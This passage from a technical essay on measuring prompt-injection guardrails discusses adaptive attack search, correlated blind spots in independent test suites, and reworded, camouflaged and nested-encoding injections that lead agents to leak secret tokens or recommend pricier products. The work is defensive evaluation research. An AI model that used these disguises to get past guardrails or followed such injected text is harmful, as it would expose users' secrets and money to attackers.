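The adaptive score should be the lowest of the three, since an attacker who has studied the guardrail can still use any ordinary disguise. It may not be if the search is weak or the test's rules exclude known attacks. For example, Ma and colleagues require their program to return a new injection, even if one of the existing attacks it started from works better. With no defence, their attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58.6% for the fixed attack. They point out that a real attacker could choose the better of the two for each target.

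A tester can combine the results of the independent suite and the adaptive search. Suppose each supplies one version of the same 100 requests, and every version works without the guardrail. With the guardrail on, 35 of the independent versions and 20 of the adaptive versions get through, and 12 requests get through in both versions. An attacker who tried both versions would succeed with 35 + 20 − 12 = 43 requests, so the guardrail stops 57%. This combined score can't be higher than either the independent score of 65% or the adaptive score of 80%. The developer should report it as the best available estimate of how often the guardrail stops a determined attacker, and include the other two scores to explain it.

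More information can also make a search worse. When Ma and colleagues gave their program the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The program favoured injections that could get past the detector but were less likely to persuade the agent. An adaptive obfuscator could similarly choose disguises so heavy that the target model can't read them.

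To check whether a search stopped too early, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attempts and seeing whether attack success rises. This check suits obfuscators well. In Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, adaptive attacks in a coding environment succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

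The other check is to run the search on a defence with a known weakness. A developer could remove the Base64 decoder from a copy of the normaliser, confirm that Base64 attacks now get through, and have the tester run the search without knowing what changed. If the search doesn't find the gap, its failure to beat the real guardrail is weak evidence that the guardrail is robust.

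## What an independent suite still misses

An independent suite can expose a gap in a guardrail only if the suite's author thought of a disguise that the guardrail's developers overlooked. If both overlooked the same transform family, the suite contains no example of it and the gap doesn't lower the score. This can happen even when the two sides work separately, because separation only stops them from copying each other. Nobody appears to have measured how often guardrails and their test suites share such omissions. The closest evidence comes from an old dispute about software reliability.

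### Programmers who worked apart and failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a simple anti-missile program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project but could consult any reference books.

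Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. It failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the versions averaged about 700 failures in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two tests eight versions failed together.

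Some of the shared faults were omissions. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of those cases. Having the same teacher can't explain such overlaps, because the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities.

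Programs can also fail on the same input because of different faults. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined such failures in the same 27 versions. Similarly, a guardrail's developer may omit a transform because they have never heard of it, while the suite's author may omit it because they thought it too hard for the target model to read.

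Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected to the experiment. They considered the program too small, the students' methods too casual, the testing inadequate and the rules for keeping programmers apart poorly documented. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

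In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson respond that the UCLA team counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed independently. The strongest part of their reply is a NASA experiment with 20 programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used a development method close to the critics' own, and the results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces shared faults, since nobody had compared two processes on the same problem.

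Separate versions were still useful. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three versions failed about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single version. That is roughly a 17-fold improvement, but it would have been several hundred-fold if the versions had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) also finds clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain, but no agreement on how much. Independent test suites probably bring some gain too, though its size is similarly uncertain.

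### How often two authors overlook the same family

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for almost every programmer, so failures cluster on those.

The model also works for disguises. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen author overlooks transform family *x*. Two authors who work separately both overlook it with probability *q*(*x*)². The average over all families is

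E[*q*²] = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*)

where E means the average and Var(*q*) is the variance, which measures how much families differ in how easily authors overlook them. The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every family is equally easy to overlook, which is implausible when some are as well known as Base64.

Suppose each author overlooks a family with probability 0.1 if it is in the better-known half and 0.7 if it is in the more obscure half. The average is 0.4, so treating two authors' omissions as independent gives 0.4², or 16%, as the share of families both overlook. The correct share is (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ 2, or 25%.

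If one of these authors builds the guardrail and the other builds the suite, the guardrail's developer overlooks 40 out of 100 families on average. The suite includes only 15 of those and omits the other 25.

This also makes the score too high. The suite contains 60 families, and the developer overlooked 15 of them, so the guardrail seems to cover 75% of disguises when it covers 60%. With the earlier detection rates of 0.95 on restored text and 0.20 on the rest, true recall is 0.65. Measured recall would be 0.95 with a matched suite and about 0.76 with the independent one. Using a separate author removes more than half, but not all, of the error in this example. The calculation assumes that attackers use every family equally often and that the normaliser works on every family its developer thought of.

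More authors reduce the overlap, but much more slowly than independence would suggest.

| Authors who contribute to the suite | Families that they and the developer all overlook | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 1.0% |

Each extra author costs about as much as the last, and many of the transforms will be repeats. Authors who search in different ways may be a better investment. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two authors A and B, the probability that both overlook a family becomes

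E[*q*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*q*<sub>A</sub>]E[*q*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to miss the same families and negative if one tends to find what the other misses.

For example, the developer might work from published lists of attacks, with the probabilities above, while the tester studies records of what users type. If the tester overlooks each family with probability 0.4, the covariance is zero and both overlook 16% of families, although the tester is no more thorough than before. If the tester's pattern is the exact reverse of the developer's, which is unlikely in practice, both overlook only 7%, fewer than under independence.

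An independent suite requires a tester with a different background, such as someone who has worked on spam filters or who writes in another script. That tester may leave out familiar disguises, so the developer still needs a matched suite to check those disguises.

The comparison between programs and obfuscators is weak in several ways. Knight and Leveson could draw a million inputs from a realistic simulation, but there is no complete list of transform families from which to estimate *q*. Even for ordinary software, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because the variance is decisive and its parameters are hard to estimate. Eckhardt and Lee also assume that authors come from one population, but a tester looking for gaps may think differently from a developer trying to close them.

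Attackers miss some disguises too. A disguise that everyone has missed does no harm until someone discovers it, but it can then spread quickly. The model is good evidence that omissions will overlap and that using different methods should help, but the 25% figure is only an illustration.

### Shared sources

Two authors who never meet can still learn from the same material. Knight and Leveson let their students use the same reference books because separate companies would too. Guardrail authors and obfuscator authors have at least four sources in common.

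| Shared source | What both sides may miss | What would help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published taxonomies of attacks | Families that the taxonomy omits | Records of real typing, and research on spam and plagiarism | Reading time, and a privacy review of the records |
| Public tools that generate disguises | Transforms and settings that the tools lack | Writing some transforms from scratch | More programming, and more bugs to find |
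| Unicode's table of confusable characters | Look-alikes missing from the table | Comparing images of characters in common fonts | Someone has to review the doubtful matches |
| Language models | Disguises that the models rarely suggest | Different models for each side, with people writing part of the suite | People's time, and different models may still have similar training data |

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard character codes, publishes its table to help software spot deceptive text, so both sides have an obvious reason to use it.

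Language models could make shared omissions more common because they make extra versions so cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming and that people have started using LLMs to produce many versions of a program. A developer could generate 20 obfuscators the same way. In the extreme case, one model writes both sides and always makes the same choices, so *q* is either 0 or 1 for every family. If the model overlooks 40% of families as a developer, it overlooks the same 40% as a tester, and the other 19 obfuscators add nothing. Real models vary their answers, so the overlap should be smaller, but it could still exceed the overlap between people, as it did for GPT-4's solutions to a programming assignment.

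### Attacks with nothing to decode

Better sources will add disguises to a suite, but an attack can also be written in ordinary language. A suite that changes only the characters of its payloads can't include those attacks, however many transforms it has.

Rahman and Kim tested the effect of wording on the same kind of agent they used for their encoding experiment. GPT-4o leaked its secret token in none of 200 trials with ten kinds of openly worded or conventionally hidden injection. They then rewrote one of these attacks in seven ways that made passing on the token look like a routine part of the task, and ran 20 trials with the original and 20 with each new version. The original and two of the new versions never worked. Three others worked in 10%, 40% and 70% of trials, and the remaining two worked every time.

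Small changes in wording had large effects. Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of the two most successful versions five times, and the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. They estimate that an attacker who picked three of these paraphrases at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one working. In a suite with a single wording for each idea, the same idea could therefore appear harmless or highly effective, depending on the wording. Adding several wordings helps, but a person has to check that each one still makes the same request.

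The experiment has clear limits. Thirteen new pages built around other pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so finding a new pretext that works seems much harder than rewording a known one. The ChatGPT product resisted in all 48 valid trials, for reasons that Rahman and Kim could not determine. Their agent takes only one step, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

GPT-4o-mini, given a prompt that listed ways of leaking a secret, flagged all 80 pages it checked from this group of attacks and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because they wrote the prompt with the attack in mind. A detector without such a prompt might do much worse, and a suite of encodings would not show the difference.

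An operator can also limit what the agent can do. If it can send data only to approved addresses, no wording or encoding can get the token to the attacker's server, but the agent also can't send legitimate messages anywhere else. Another option is to split the agent in two, so that one part reads the page without having the token and the other acts without seeing the page. On Llama-3.1-8B, the split stopped all 80 of these attacks, and nine of ten ordinary summaries were still satisfactory. Rahman and Kim expect it to reduce usefulness more on tasks where the agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads.

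Other attacks imitate the document around them. In Pai (2026), *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, a language model reads a document, such as a financial report or a contract, and adds a passage in the same style that supports the conclusion the attacker wants. In Pai's earlier work, the filter Llama Guard 3 detected none of these passages. The new study covers 45 tasks and 3,510 trials. The table shows how often the agent followed the attacker.

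| Agent | Open instruction, no defence | Camouflaged, no defence | Camouflaged, document paraphrased first | Camouflaged, with Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.4% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

A suite needs both open and camouflaged instructions. Testing only open ones would make Claude Haiku look perfectly safe, but against Gemini they worked better than the camouflaged ones.

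Paraphrasing the document before the agent reads it was the most consistent defence. It removes the authoritative phrasing these attacks depend on, so it works like a normaliser that needs no list of disguises. Pai estimates that it adds one to two seconds and $0.001 to $0.003 per document. It did not reduce the agents' success at their ordinary tasks, but up to 13.3% of attacks on financial documents still worked.

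These results may not hold for real documents, because Pai used synthetic ones. Claude Haiku was both the paraphraser and the judge, and no person checked its verdicts. The Llama Guard figures come from only 45 trials each, half as many as the others.

Camouflaged attacks take a lot of work to add to a suite. An obfuscator can apply Base64 to any list of payloads, but a camouflaged passage has to suit its document, so testers need to generate a new one for each document and have someone check that it still serves the attacker's goal.

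An attack may contain no instructions. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied agents that shop for users through Google's AP2 payment protocol. In one attack, a product description includes a factual claim about stock or which product replaces another, and the agent recommends a more expensive item as a result. This worked in 73.3% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A detector has no command to find, and the same sentence could be true and harmless in another listing.

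That paper's remedy is to ask the user to confirm the choice when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products. This alerted the user to all 68 attacks in the test. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget. Whether a guardrail benchmark should include such attacks depends on its threat model, since a misleading product description is closer to ordinary fraud than to a disguised command.

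### Combined and divided disguises

Louck and colleagues also built a text scanner as a secondary defence, and they list which disguises it detects.

| Disguise | Does the scanner detect it? |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, invisible characters and full-width letters | Yes |
| HTML character codes, HTML comments and code blocks | Yes |
| Text in six languages other than English | Yes |
| Identifiers divided among several fields | Partly |
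| Base64 | No |
| URL encoding | No |
| One encoding inside another | Not tested |

Detecting each disguise separately doesn't guarantee detecting them in combination. The scanner recognizes look-alike letters, for example, but would probably miss them inside Base64, which it doesn't decode.

Louck and colleagues suggest decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning the result at every stage. This takes more time, and each decoding step could cause false alarms on ordinary text. The developer also has to limit the number of steps and the size of the output, because a small compressed file can expand enormously. An attacker can then add one more layer than the limit allows, if the target model can still read the result.

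The number of transform combinations grows too fast for a suite to include them all. Twelve transform families give 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. A guardrail that misses 17 of the 132 pairs still has a 5% chance of catching every pair in a random sample of 20. Testing all 132 pairs with 100 attacks each would require 13,200 texts. A guardrail can process that many easily, but the tester should run the comprehension test on each pair first and then focus on the readable ones.

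A suite that sends each attack as a single text also misses attacks split across several messages or tool calls. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude split attacks from their benchmark, and Rahman and Kim acknowledge that they did not test a token that leaves in several pieces. A guardrail can reduce the risk by joining recent messages before checking them, but it must then store more of the conversation and process longer texts, and harmless messages may look suspicious when combined.

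### How a suite ages

Even a suite that covers today's disguises well becomes less informative over time. Louck and colleagues describe their public benchmark as a regression set because developers can train on it. They plan to withhold the labels for some future rounds and announce dated test periods. Sealing and rotating a suite has a similar effect but requires a steady supply of new transform families.

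The target model also changes. GPT-4o couldn't write Base32 in Rahman and Kim's test, so a tester might have dropped that encoding as harmless. Suppose the guardrail misses 80% of Base32 attacks. None succeed against a model that can't read them. If the operator switches to a model that reads 90% of them and complies with half of those, the success rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, although the guardrail's recall hasn't changed. The comprehension results for Base64 suggest that newer models can bring such changes.

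A newer model isn't necessarily safer against plain-language attacks either. Louck and colleagues found that the misleading product claim worked in 23.3% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 73.3% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It worked in 1.2% of trials with Claude Opus 5.

An operator who replaces the target model should therefore repeat the comprehension test and the undefended baseline, including for disguises that the old model couldn't read. This needs no new transforms, and the model fees can be low. Louck and colleagues paid $7.35 to run 1,440 scenarios on eight models, though checking the results by hand would cost more.

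Attackers' habits also change, and rerunning the old suite won't show that. Developers can look for new disguises in user reports and in messages the guardrail flagged, though this takes staff time and raises privacy concerns. They should also review a random sample of the messages the guardrail let through, because a disguise that worked unnoticed won't appear in the reports or flagged messages.
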